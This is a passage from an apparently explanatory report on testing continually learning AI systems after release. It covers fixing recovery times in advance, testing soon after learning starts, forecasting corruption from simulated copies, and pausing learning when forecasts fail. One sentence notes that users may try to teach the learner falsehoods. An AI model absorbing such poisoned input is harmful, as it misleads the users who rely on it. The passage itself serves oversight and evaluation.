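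The evaluator should fix the permitted recovery time in advance, because otherwise a developer can describe any loss as temporary. Tests should be most frequent just after learning begins, when the stability gap is largest. If testing that often takes too many resources, the developer can keep the old version in service until the new one has recovered.

### Forecasting a learner that keeps changing

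Even frequent tests find damage only after it has happened. One proposal is to forecast, before release, how a learner that changes in service will behave. In a 2019 proposal described by Feng and colleagues, the FDA took a step in this direction by asking manufacturers of medical software to list the changes they expect to make and the procedure that will keep each one safe. A forecast would add a prediction of what those changes will do.

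The evaluator could make 20 copies of the learner, give each a different simulated month of user data, and test them all on the reference set. If 2 of the 20 break the corruption bound, the estimated risk for a real month is 10%, with an exact 95% interval from 1% to 32%. The copies would also show which items fail most often, so the evaluator could watch those after release.

The size of the weight changes is a poor guide to corruption, though a forecast based on it might take less compute. For evolution strategies, a formula that Schweighofer and colleagues take from earlier work predicts that random drift in the weights grows in proportion to the number of training steps and shrinks as the method tries more changes per step. But Cognizant reports that a corrected version of the method still changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did, even though the average loss on earlier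 tasks was close to zero.

The main weakness of any forecast is that it relies on simulated data. Real users may bring new topics, and some may try to teach the learner falsehoods, so the interval from the copies covers only months like the simulated ones. The evaluator can register the forecast before release and compare it with the corruption measured each month. If the results repeatedly fall outside the predicted range, the developer should stop relying on the forecast and pause learning until the evaluator has tested the current version.
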